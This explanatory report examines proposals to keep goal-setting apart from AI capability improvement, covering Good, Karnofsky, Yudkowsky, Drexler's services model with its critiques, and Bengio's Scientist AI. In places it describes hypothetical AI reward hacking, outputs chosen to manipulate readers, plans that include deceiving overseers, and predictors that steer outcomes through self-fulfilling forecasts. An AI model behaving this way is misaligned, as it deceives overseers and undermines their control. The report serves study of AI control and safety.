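# Keeping goal selection separate from capability improvement in AI

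## What would be kept apart, and why

AI systems now do much of the work of building better AI systems. They write training code, run experiments and suggest changes to the methods that produce the next model. Researchers call this AI research automation. It makes more concrete an old worry that a machine able to improve machines might be very hard to correct or stop if it also pursued a lasting aim. One answer is to separate the two, so that no system that can improve AI also has lasting aims.

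People disagree about whether this separation could work, partly because the everyday meanings of "goal", "tool" and "agent" blur the distinctions at issue.

### Terms

Goal selection means deciding what to achieve, rather than how to achieve it. If a manager decides that a program's speed matters more than its memory use and tells an engineer to make it run twice as fast, the manager has selected the goal, and the engineer chooses only the method. Capability-improvement work is the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable, through better training methods, data, code or chips.

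A bounded goal has a set task, a budget and an end point, such as raising a particular test score by Friday using at most 200 hours of computing time. An open-ended goal, such as "make AI as capable as possible" or "keep this company profitable", outlasts any one assignment and has no built-in limit on scope or resources. Pursuing a bounded goal can still do harm, as robbing a bank by Friday would, but the pursuit ends.

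A tool returns information or designs and leaves the action to its user, while an agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, whoever set the goal. A program that books a flight on request is an agent in this sense even though it didn't choose the destination, whereas in ordinary speech "agent" tends to suggest self-chosen aims. The distinction between tools and agents is therefore different from the distinction between systems that select goals and systems that don't. If a laboratory's managers always accept a tool's recommendation about which problem to work on next, that tool has far more influence over goals than an agent that repairs whatever bug it receives.

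### One cycle of AI research

Goal selection happens in places that are easy to overlook. The following example traces a single round of capability-improvement work by a hypothetical team that wants its language model to write better computer programs.

| Step | In the example | Does anyone choose a goal here? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Would cleaner training data make the model a better programmer? | Yes. Programming will improve, and something else will wait. |
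| Choose a measure of success | The share of 500 unseen programming tasks that the model solves | Yes. The measure settles what "better" means. |
| Propose a change | Remove near-duplicate files from the training data | No, as long as the question and the measure stand. |
| Run the experiment | Train two small models, one on each version of the data | No. |
| Judge the result | The cleaned data adds three points, but the model explains its code less clearly | Sometimes. With a mixed result, someone has to decide what counts. |
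| Adopt the change | Train the next full-size model on the cleaned data | Yes, in part. Someone weighs the gain against its cost and risk. |

The choice of measure is probably the most consequential entry in the table, because whoever writes the measure also sets the goal in practice. The team can't train a model directly on "better at programming", so it trains and selects on the 500 tasks, and whatever raises the score on them tends to survive. If a model learns to satisfy the automatic checks without writing sound programs, the score still rises. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

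When each improved model does the work of the next round, the cycle becomes a loop in which AI produces better AI, usually called recursive self-improvement. One system doesn't have to make all six decisions. People could keep control of the question, the measure and the adoption and hand over the rest, which is roughly the cautious version of the separation.

### Five degrees of goal selection

The cycle suggests a way to rank systems by how much goal selection they do. The ranking is this report's own, not a standard scale from the literature.

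1. Carrying out a given step. The system trains the two small models with the settings it receives.
2. Choosing steps towards a fixed measure. The system receives the 500 tasks and a computing budget, and works out for itself what to try.
3. Choosing sub-problems. The system finds that the model fails mostly on long programs, makes long programs a project of its own, and devises a test for progress on it. The new target is an instrumental goal, something pursued because it helps with another goal.
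4. Choosing the objective or the measure. The system decides that programming is the thing to improve, or that the 500 tasks are the wrong test and a different set should replace them.
5. Holding a goal that outlasts the assignment. The project ends, the budget is gone, and the system still favours whatever advances some aim it had all along.

In practice, a system that chooses its own sub-problems can easily end up choosing the measure too. If it is allowed to write its own test for "progress on long programs", it is already writing small measures, and after enough of them the original 500 tasks may have little influence on its day-to-day work.

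Holding a lasting goal also differs in kind from the other four. Those describe what a system may decide within a job, so a supervisor can identify them from the job description, whereas a lasting goal is a property of the system itself. A system assigned only to run other people's scripts could still have one, and a supervisor could not tell from the scripts. Narrow assignments limit what such a system can do about its goal on any given day, but they do not show that the goal is absent.

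The first four degrees are all compatible with bounded goals, since even a system that picks its own objective can pick one with a budget and a deadline. A separation that forbids only open-ended goals therefore leaves the system a lot of initiative. A stricter version, in which people also choose the objectives and measures, gives people more control but makes progress slower.

### Two halves

The separation makes two demands, and either could hold while the other failed.

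The first demand is that systems that improve AI, such as those that design training methods or chips, have no open-ended goals. They would work on bounded assignments and stop when they finished. K. Eric Drexler's model of AI development as a set of services is one such design. The second demand is that agents with goals, perhaps open-ended ones, lack the means of improvement. An agent that runs a warehouse year after year would have no access to its own training code, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the computing power needed for experiments, so someone else would have to fix it if it worked badly.

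These demands have different drawbacks. In theory, improvers with bounded goals can keep improving AI as fast as people direct them. The warehouse agent loses some performance, since an agent that could fix its own faults overnight would presumably be a better product.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic source of the fear behind this separation is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

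Good's conclusion has a condition that quotations often drop. The philosopher David Chalmers leaves it out when he quotes the passage. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, where the full sentence says the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was in favor of building an ultraintelligent machine, and the abstract of his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. But a happy outcome requires the machine to be obedient as well as a superb designer, and the argument for the explosion only supports the claim that it would be a superb designer.

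In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a talented baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good recognized that a "selfish" machine might not want to design its own superior replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. One of the earliest statements of the idea therefore deliberately joins what the separation would keep apart, by giving a machine with its own interests the means to grow in order to secure its cooperation.

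Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument in steps. Human-level AI will arrive, AI beyond any human will follow it, and AI vastly beyond any human will follow that. He also worked through what happens if speed compounds along with intelligence. Suppose a machine needs two years, as measured by its own rate of working, to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total is

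2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

for an unlimited number of generations. Chalmers grants that physical limits would cut the series short. The arithmetic also depends heavily on the constant 10 per cent. After ten generations, with almost the whole four years gone, the machines run about a thousand times faster but are only about 2.6 times as intelligent. If each generation's gain in intelligence were half the one before, intelligence would level off at about 21 per cent above the start, however many generations followed. The case for an explosion thus rests on how the returns to research behave, which Good's reasoning leaves open.

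Chalmers qualifies each step in his version with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Separating goal selection from capability improvement is an attempt to create defeaters on purpose. Denying agents the means of improvement is active prevention. Giving an improver only bounded goals is a form of disinclination, because nothing in the system starts another round of improvement once the assignment is over.

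People may still start new rounds of improvement repeatedly, so requiring improvers to have no open-ended goals does not prevent an intelligence explosion. It lets people decide whether to continue after each round and what the extra capability is for. How much this is worth depends on whether they have time to look at the results between rounds.

Good's argument concerns what machines could design and assumes nothing about what they are trying to do. The danger comes from adding an open-ended goal. If people supply the reason for each round of improvement, they can withdraw it. If the reason is that greater capability serves the system's own goal, each round makes the system better able to pursue that goal and to get around anyone who objects. In a weak system, a slightly wrong goal does little harm before someone notices and fixes it. Repeated improvement multiplies the system's power to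 act on the mistake without tending to correct it.

### Karnofsky's tools

The best-known early proposal for getting intelligence from an AI without giving it a goal came from outside AI research. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, an assessment of a small charity (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The Institute expected such an AI to maximise a utility function, a numerical score for how good an outcome is, and wanted to ensure that the function was benign. Karnofsky thought that an AI built this way would be extraordinarily dangerous even if the best people available had checked the function. He also thought the Institute had overlooked an alternative kind of software that people already used on their phones.

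Google Maps is better than any person at planning routes. It scores many routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and search again. Tricking the driver would not help the program do anything it was built to do, because none of that depends on whether the driver takes the route.

Karnofsky generalised this into two short programs, one for an agent and one for a tool. Both first calculate which action, A, would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent's next instruction is "Execute Action A", while the tool's is "Summarize this calculation", along with the likely consequences and the runners-up. Programmers can choose between the two designs wherever they can isolate the calculation. Karnofsky distinguished the tool from the "oracle" of earlier discussions, an AI with a goal of its own that its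 makers keep locked in a box. On his account, the tool contains nothing that needs locking up, and describing it as wanting something is a category error.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that powerful AI will come from self-improvement, which requires an agent. He answered that a tool could improve itself for a set number of iterations, or until it reached a set level of intelligence, and the result would be another tool. This is capability improvement under a bounded goal, and it may be the earliest clear sketch of the first half of the separation. To the objection that a system must act to gather data, he replied that it can take its data as given and recommend what to collect next. People would check these requests until experience showed that it was safe to stop. He argued that anyone who builds an agent anyway, to outrun rivals, is ignoring ordinary caution and is unlikely to wait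 for a theory of benign goals. He concluded that this danger calls for security measures.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, answered within months in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not a design, and that the hard problems remain when someone tries to write the program. He did not argue that tools were a bad idea.

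Google Maps does not score every route when it calculates an answer, and a general planner could not score every plan. The planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube, for which computer scientists needed some thirty years of mathematics and programming to produce a method that solves any position in at most twenty moves. To beat humans at such problems, a planner would need to do original research and write new code. On this view, a sufficiently good tool already does, as part of its calculation, much of the work that the separation is meant to divide up and supervise.

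Displaying the plan to the user is a harder problem. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, no human reader can verify that the protein will fold as promised. If plans must be understandable to people, the program ends up selecting its explanations by their effect on a human mind. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The forecast was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. The harm came from optimising what the user reads, even though no one instructed the program to harm the patient.

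Karnofsky's good answer, given in the comments, was that the display need not be optimised at all. He proposed computing the plan of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent, and printing it with a fixed routine that has no score to maximise. Another fixed routine would answer users' questions. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and carry it out by other means. This answers the disease example, because the program would no longer choose its words for their effects. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's predictions come from a vast mixture of programs whose inner workings would be unrecognisable to a reader, and that a simple printing routine could not make an alien plan understandable. The dilemma is that a fixed display may be honest but useless, and making it useful may require modelling its reader.

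Karnofsky's argument fits AI research better than it fits medicine. A laboratory can find out that cleaner data helps, without understanding why, by training two small models and comparing them. But the comparison will not reveal a fault that the 500 tasks do not test for.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software is naturally tool-like. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice software that requires their approval and forget the rest. Designers leave out human approval when it is slow or adds little. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, later extended this into an argument that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as cheaper.

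Karnofsky later partly changed his mind. In 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had also counted on being able to see how a system reached its answers, and deep learning made that hard. He still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

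His example of the two short programs now looks half right for language models. A model by itself returns text and leaves the reader to act on it, as a tool does. It becomes an agent when someone adds a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it proposes. Displaying an action and executing it are therefore separate steps, much as he said they would be. But the scaffold can be a few dozen lines of code, which anyone with access to the model can write.

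## Automating AI research as a set of bounded services

Karnofsky's tool would improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, but he did not describe the parts it would need. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer and early advocate of nanotechnology, worked out a design at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had shaped the debate, and safety researchers had mostly studied a single machine that rewrites itself until it far surpasses people and then acts on the world to achieve its goal. Drexler thought this picture conflated a process that improves AI with an agent that pursues a goal, and he argued that the process can run without the agent.

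Drexler called his alternative "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, typically with a bounded goal. Translating a document is a service, and so is developing a new service. A collection of systems that can develop new services on request can come to cover any task, even if no single system can do everything. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", but doesn't suggest a single agent.

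### One task at a time

If AI can eventually automate any task that people do, it can automate the remaining human tasks in AI research, one by one, and each task it automates speeds up work on the rest. Progress could be as fast as in Good's intelligence explosion, but it would not require Good's machine. Drexler's examples of these tasks include devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of them requires competence at everything; a chip designer does not have to know how someone built the benchmark. Researchers had already automated a few of these tasks by 2019. They had used reinforcement learning to discover new network designs and training rules, although people still had to define the range of possibilities to search.

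Drexler argues that a self-improving agent would be harder to build than an automated research system. To improve itself, the agent would have to contain the equivalent of an automated laboratory, and putting that laboratory inside a single agent would not make it simpler. The agent would also have to be tightly integrated, autonomous and able to act in the world.

Drexler also makes an argument about timing. In the usual disaster story, a machine first becomes good at improving AI and then uses that skill to gain the abilities it needs to seize control. Its developers would therefore have an excellent AI-building system before they had a dangerous one. They could use it for ordinary research tasks, and Drexler sees no practical reason to build it into an opaque agent. He describes agents as "useful products, not necessary components" of AI research. This argument shows that developers would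 have a choice, but it doesn't show that they would choose well.

The design also relies on separating learning from acting. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. People rarely work this way, but software normally does, and each released version of an AI system can stay unchanged. In reinforcement learning, rewards are used only during training, and the trained system works without them. Drexler gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that improves without any car modifying itself. The cars send their experience to a central developer, which can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send a better version back to the whole fleet.

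### A better optimiser, stage by stage

An optimiser is the rule by which a training program adjusts a network's weights after each batch of examples. A better optimiser lets developers reach the same quality with less computing power. The table traces a hypothetical new optimiser through Drexler's scheme, where it helps produce a translation program.

| Stage | What the system does | What developers score it on |
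|---|---|---|
| Search | Proposes new rules and tries them on small networks | Low error after a fixed amount of training, minus a charge for computing |
| Evaluation | Tests the best rules on problems that the search never used | How accurately it predicts each rule's performance |
| System building | Trains a translation program with the chosen rule | The finished program's quality and running cost |
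| Application | Translates documents | The quality and cost of each translation |
| Upgrading | Collects errors from many copies and trains a replacement | Fewer errors in the next version |

The released translation program does not contain the optimiser, which is no longer needed by then. But developers can use the new rule to train the next search system, which may find an even better rule. This makes the process recursive without requiring any system to work on itself. The old search system stays unchanged until its successor replaces it. Drexler likewise argues that in AI systems for engineering design, no component has the task of optimising its own structure or the state of the world.

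Separate components also let supervisors monitor which services each one calls on. A component cannot pass on information that it never had, whatever private code it uses internally. Drexler imagines a system that organises food production. Its use of services for preparing and delivering food would be no cause for concern, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should raise an alarm, even though no one can read the inner workings of either system. Supervisors can also have one system criticise another's proposals, or commission competing designs and compare them.

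In the ranking given earlier, the search system only chooses steps towards a fixed measure. Someone else chose that measure, and someone decided to use computing time on optimisers rather than on cleaner data. Drexler leaves such decisions to people, but he also mentions "R&D-management components" that allocate resources among research activities. These components are the part of the design most likely to select goals, and he does not say how much they may decide.

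### Optimisation as a constraint

Drexler argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task often makes an AI system less dangerous. Many other writers on AI risk treat strong optimisation as a source of danger, since a system that searches harder for ways to achieve its goal will find more ways that nobody wanted. Drexler's reason is that optimising for one job removes whatever does not help with it, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Well-optimised components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". For example, if developers penalise a translation program for the computing it uses, a version that uses some of it for unrelated planning will score worse than a version that doesn't.

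Drexler states that the argument requires an objective limited in space, time and scope, and a score that penalises resource use and unwanted side effects. Under these conditions, optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and so is optimising the system that does the optimising. Limits at one level can therefore persist at the next.

Even under these conditions, optimisation removes only what fails to raise the score. Suppose a translation program uses 5 per cent of its computing to predict which mistakes its graders will overlook. If this raises its score more than using that computing for translation would, optimisation will preserve and strengthen it. Drexler's race car analogy is therefore a good argument that optimisation will remove scheming that doesn't raise the score, but it gives no reason to expect the same of reward hacking, which does raise it.

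A bounded service can also produce an unbounded plan. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this in the comments on Shah (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah of the work of the same name. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service may stop after an hour, but Dai saw nothing in that limit to prevent the plan from including the deception of anyone who might interfere, or even human extinction. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai worried that someone in a hurry would remove the human-readable stage and feed plans straight to a machine that carries them out.

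Shah conceded that an earlier reply of his had been wrong. The dangerous intermediate aims would now belong to the plan rather than the service, and he thought this made them easier to find and fix. That seems right where people can understand the plan. It is also a weaker claim than the one about race cars, because the limits on the planner now provide only part of the safety, and the rest comes from someone inspecting the output.

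### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

Yudkowsky objected that a program that chooses its words for their effects may manipulate the reader. Drexler agrees that this is a danger and proposes that developers instead judge advice by the result it would have if the client followed it, ignoring how likely the client is to follow it.

A small example shows the difference. Plan A would be worth 10 points to the client, who has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it. Plan B would be worth 6, with a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. If rejected advice is worth nothing, an adviser scored on actual results expects

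A: 0.3 × 10 = 3  B: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

and does better by recommending the inferior plan, or by overselling the good one. If the score assumes acceptance, A gets 10 and B gets 6, and overselling adds nothing. The adviser can then lay out several options with their costs and risks and leave the choice to the client.

This improves on Karnofsky's fixed display because the program can still work at being useful. It is harder to apply than it looks from the arithmetic, because developers observe results only for advice that clients actually took. A medical adviser scored on outcomes for patients who follow its advice could raise its average by wording the advice in a way that discourages the sickest ones. Preventing this would require a good estimate of what would have happened to the patients who said no. Drexler acknowledges that a plan may still satisfy the request in a perverse way, and that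 catching such plans depends on how well the system assesses its own options.

### People outside the inner loop

If people must approve every step, automated research slows to their pace. Drexler avoids this by distinguishing participation, guidance and monitoring. A participant does part of the work within a round, so the round has to wait for them. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that people can step in. Guidance and monitoring can both happen alongside the loop without delaying it. In the optimiser example, an engineer who approves each candidate rule is participating, while one who chooses the error measure and later checks whether the translations improved is guiding.

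Drexler makes this claim only for basic research. A new optimiser has no direct effect on the outside world until someone uses it to build something. Building products for people does require human involvement, which he counts as part of the work because a developer has to find out what users want.

The distinction shows that oversight need not slow the work. Whether it still gives people control depends on how much the system changes between reviews. Suppose a loop completes a round every six hours and people review it once a week. The reviews cause no delay, but 28 rounds pass between them, and if each round makes the system 1 per cent better, it is about 32 per cent better by the next review. People can still stop the loop, but each decision covers all the changes made since anyone last looked. Drexler leaves the details of monitoring outside his scope and expects later experience to settle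 them.

Basic research is also less isolated than the claim implies, because a flaw in an optimiser can spread to every system that developers train with it, whereas a bad translation program harms its own users.

### Where services shade into agents

Drexler argues that general-purpose agents offer "no compelling value", but he concedes at the end of the same chapter that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Anyone with access to services that can build any AI system can ask them to build a dangerous agent, so the services make such agents easier to build. He expects that someone will build one unless others actively prevent it, since many people have long wanted to.

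Agents could also arise unintentionally, if individually harmless and bounded services interacted in ways that amount to pursuing a goal. Drexler thinks researchers would encounter small cases first and learn which arrangements to avoid, and he considers this easier than confining a machine that works against the people confining it. He calls for further study of the conditions under which such agents could arise. The hardest case on his list is that people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

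Drexler's main reassurance is that very capable services would exist before dangerous agents did. People could use these services to prepare defences, including systems that watch for such agents and advisers that help with the unsolved problems of controlling them. Dai asked when people would have time to prepare. If the services are good enough to build strong defences, someone could presumably join them into an agent, or use them to design one, almost immediately. Shah suggested that Drexler would expect the agent to be not much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that this would make special defences unnecessary, yet Drexler spends a chapter on them. Shah, who was broadly sympathetic, agreed that the point was crucial and that the arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

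These concessions do not undermine the technical claim that research can be recursive without an agent at its centre. But the design does not prevent agents from appearing elsewhere, and it makes them cheaper to build.

### Ngo's dilemma

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, criticized it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are easier to make safe but will struggle to compete with a unified system, even when combined.

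Ngo doubted that many tasks divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations and reading, that changed as he wrote. He could not see how to split the understanding and the writing between two services. He accepted that advanced AI might have parts, but he thought it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify or even understand each part's job when training could find a better arrangement by itself. Without that requirement, he pointed out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the whole would be as dangerous as any other agent. Shah made a related prediction. In vision and language, deep learning systems trained as a whole had beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts, so he expected structured services to arrive first and a single agent to outperform them later.

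People also use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Ngo argued that if many services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to build those once and share them. A system that learns new tasks as quickly as a person would not need retraining for each one, and would look much like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

Ngo's sharpest point is about the overseer, the system that combines the other services. To do new tasks well, it has to know which services exist, plan how to use them and follow the plan through. This takes a broad understanding of the world and perhaps episodes of arbitrary length, since some plans take a long time. Unlike a translation program, an overseer of large projects has no natural end point. If it also had a goal of its own, it could use every other service to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would break the overseer down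 into bounded services too. The disagreement would then be about whether those services could perform as well as a single overseer.

In AI research, the overseer is the management component that allocates computing time. A laboratory can bound it artificially, for example by giving it a month's budget and requiring people to approve the next month's objectives. The overseer will then favour projects that produce results within the month, or people will have to judge unfinished ones. This drawback seems tolerable when choosing among optimisers, which a small experiment can compare quickly, but more serious for research that takes a year to show results.

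Ngo thought the services model was more useful as a research agenda than as a forecast. He found it plausible that services would replace people at most difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system arrived, but he did not expect that arrangement to last. In a later comment, reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, he wrote that safety in Drexler's model comes from modularity, whereas he expects unified systems.

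### General models in specialised roles

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. Four years later, Drexler (2023) reviewed his arguments chapter by chapter in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He said this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a unified agent would be more complex to build. He also thought general agents now looked easier to achieve than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

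He defended the services model by arguing that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt one broad model to many narrow roles with extra training, or with just a prompt that sets the task. Each role can still have a budget, an end point and a limited set of tools. On this reading, the services model describes how people organise the work, so it applies whether ten models fill ten roles or one model fills them all.

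The bounded-services model still describes job assignments well, but it is much weaker as a safety argument, because the 2019 version relied on what components could not do. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation program would never plan a vehicle's path, and that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent". He already expected broad knowledge of the world to improve translation, but thought optimisation would keep the computation on the task. A general model assigned to translate can also write software and discuss military strategy, and only its prompt, extra training and available tools keep it to its role.

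Drexler expected AI systems to become skilled at AI development before they gained the skills that make a machine dangerous in the wider world. Language models also weaken this argument about timing, because a model trained on a large share of everything people have written learns about programming, persuasion and politics together. In his 2023 update, Drexler noted that such models show intelligence without goals, yet can readily play the part of a system that has them, "and hence become" one. Depending on the prompt, the same model may pursue a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest.

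Using one model for many components also weakens the checks between them. Three independent reviewers that each miss a certain fault one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot may all miss it one time in ten. A lasting goal would spread in the same way. A component that only handled vision could do little to pursue an odd goal, but in a general model the goal would be present wherever the laboratory used that model, including in the reviewers. Drexler answers that developers can make copies differ through training and prompts, and can deny them shared memory and communication. Those measures help, but copies with different prompts still share most of what they learned, so a laboratory that wants independent checks would do better to use models with different origins.

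Fixed versions are a stronger part of the design, but Shah pointed out that a trained system with access to external memory could still plan and learn while in use, even though its weights stay the same. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can pick up a project or an aim that no one will find by examining the released model. In 2019, Drexler answered that developers can control memory by restoring a system to an earlier saved state when its task is over. That works for translation, but it is less attractive for a research agent because its notes on failed experiments are part of its value.

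The line between development systems and products has blurred most. Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and described it as "instrumental in creating itself". The company had used it to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its tests. Presumably early versions worked on later ones, in which case each version could still have stayed fixed while it worked, rather than rewriting itself. But in 2019 Drexler saw little reason for a product to have the abilities of an AI developer, whereas this model is sold for those abilities, so customers who buy a programming assistant get a system that can also work on AI. A laboratory that wants to keep its deployed agents from improving themselves can no longer count on their lacking the skill, and has to deny them the means to do it.

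Drexler still defends the distributed picture in his later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, which describes AI progress as many tools steadily removing friction. Researchers once worked out the derivatives needed for training by hand, separately for each family of models, until software such as Theano automated the work and opened the field to far more people. Better methods for choosing training settings often make the search at least ten times more efficient. Each gain is modest, but the gains compound because many of the tools are themselves AI systems that the research improves. General models now take what he calls human-like roles in this process, such as proposing solutions, reviewing results and using the other tools. He regards coordination as one more task, so in his view the process does not depend on any single tool being general.

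That last step does not address Ngo's objection, which matters here because coordination is the task for which a bounded goal is hardest to write. The essay also gives a different reason for confidence than Drexler gave in 2019, when he argued that unified agents had little to offer. In a footnote to the later essay, he says that people are now making a strenuous and "probably adequate" effort to oppose a collapse of the whole ecosystem into one autonomous agent. If the separation depends on that effort, it can fail if the effort stops or falls short.

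The feedback loop between AI and AI research has tightened since Drexler's 2023 review, which said that strongly recursive basic research had not yet occurred. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that laboratories will soon have automated workforces in the hundreds of thousands, whose only objective will be to make themselves smarter. No system in Drexler's table has that objective, but both accounts can be true, because a laboratory may seek ever more capable AI while each of its agents completes a bounded assignment and stops. Drexler expected organisations that use AI services to keep seeking power and resources even if the services did not. As long as people write the assignments, the laboratory pursues its open-ended aim by giving its agents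 one bounded task at a time.

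## Training systems that have no stake in outcomes

Drexler's design limits the tasks assigned to AI components, but if training gave a general model a lasting goal, the model would bring that goal to every task. Two methods try to keep training from producing such goals. Scientist AI trains a system only to predict, and the effects of its predictions never influence its training. MONA keeps reinforcement learning but does not use later rewards to reinforce earlier actions.

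### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, traces unwanted goals to two ordinary training practices. Language models first learn to continue text that people wrote, and people write about wanting things, including wanting to survive. Developers then reward the models for how their answers affect human raters. These practices can favour outputs that push events in some direction even when no one has specified a goal.

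In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but does not act. They expected it to help human scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and help build more intelligent AI, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. That last use makes Scientist AI a candidate for the first half of the separation, in which the systems that improve AI have no open-ended goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) turned the proposal into a formal safety argument. "Disinterested" here means that the system has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

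The process begins with rewriting the training data, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. Suppose a blog post contains the sentence "Removing duplicate files makes models better programmers." An ordinary language model trains on the sentence as it stands and becomes more likely to produce it. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that a named author made this claim on a certain date. Contextualisation treats sentences as claims by default and counts only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs as facts.

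The system treats "removing duplicates helps" as a separate statement and has to estimate how likely it is to be true. Whenever a source makes a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why the source made it. Users can then ask what people say about removing duplicates, or ask whether it works, and get different answers. The system handles expressions of desire the same way. If a character in a novel says it would do anything to avoid being switched off, the data record only that the character said so. The system has to explain the remark and is not rewarded for imitating it.

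Next, a neural network, the predictor, learns to estimate the probability of any statement in a given context. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a set of starting beliefs (the prior) on all the data. For hard questions, a second component, the explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement and combines the estimates. An answer about a new optimiser could therefore include the supporting statements for people to check.

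Finally, a scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail before releasing the answer. It obtains two estimates of the chance of a specified harm, one if the answer is released and one if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. For example, if that chance is 1 in 1,000 without the answer and 2 in 1,000 with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. People choose both the harm and the threshold.

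### Training that ignores consequences

The predictor has to forecast the effects of actions, including publishing its own answers. But its training must be consequence-invariant, which means that the effects of its deployed outputs never influence how it is updated or lead training to favour one version of it over another. Developers fix the dataset before training starts and choose among saved versions using only measures computed from that dataset. If the predictor's advice later leads to a better chip, a future dataset can include that fact as one more observation, but no one rewards the predictor for it.

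Rewarding accuracy alone would not ensure that a predictor has no stake in outcomes, because some forecasts make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each tick, with odds that depend on the published forecast. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent fulfils itself. If the predictor publishes a 70 per cent chance of a rise, the number rises 70 per cent of the time. A predictor could be perfectly accurate and still move the number to +5, by forecasting a probable rise whenever it is below 5 and a probable fall whenever it is above.

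The formal definition rules out this kind of steering with a symmetry condition. If the past and the prior give no reason to expect one future more than another, swapping the two must make no difference to training. In the example, up and down are interchangeable, so a predictor that leans upwards at +3 must lean downwards just as strongly at −3. A predictor heading for +5 would break this condition by leaning upwards at both. Steering towards 0 from both sides is still allowed, because 0 is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

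The rule is demanding for a laboratory that wants to keep improving its AI, because it also bars deployment outcomes from influencing which future predictors are selected. A laboratory would normally keep the version that had given the most useful advice and build the next one from it. Under the rule, it would have to compare versions on fixed data, even if it knew that one of them had led to better chips.

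### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

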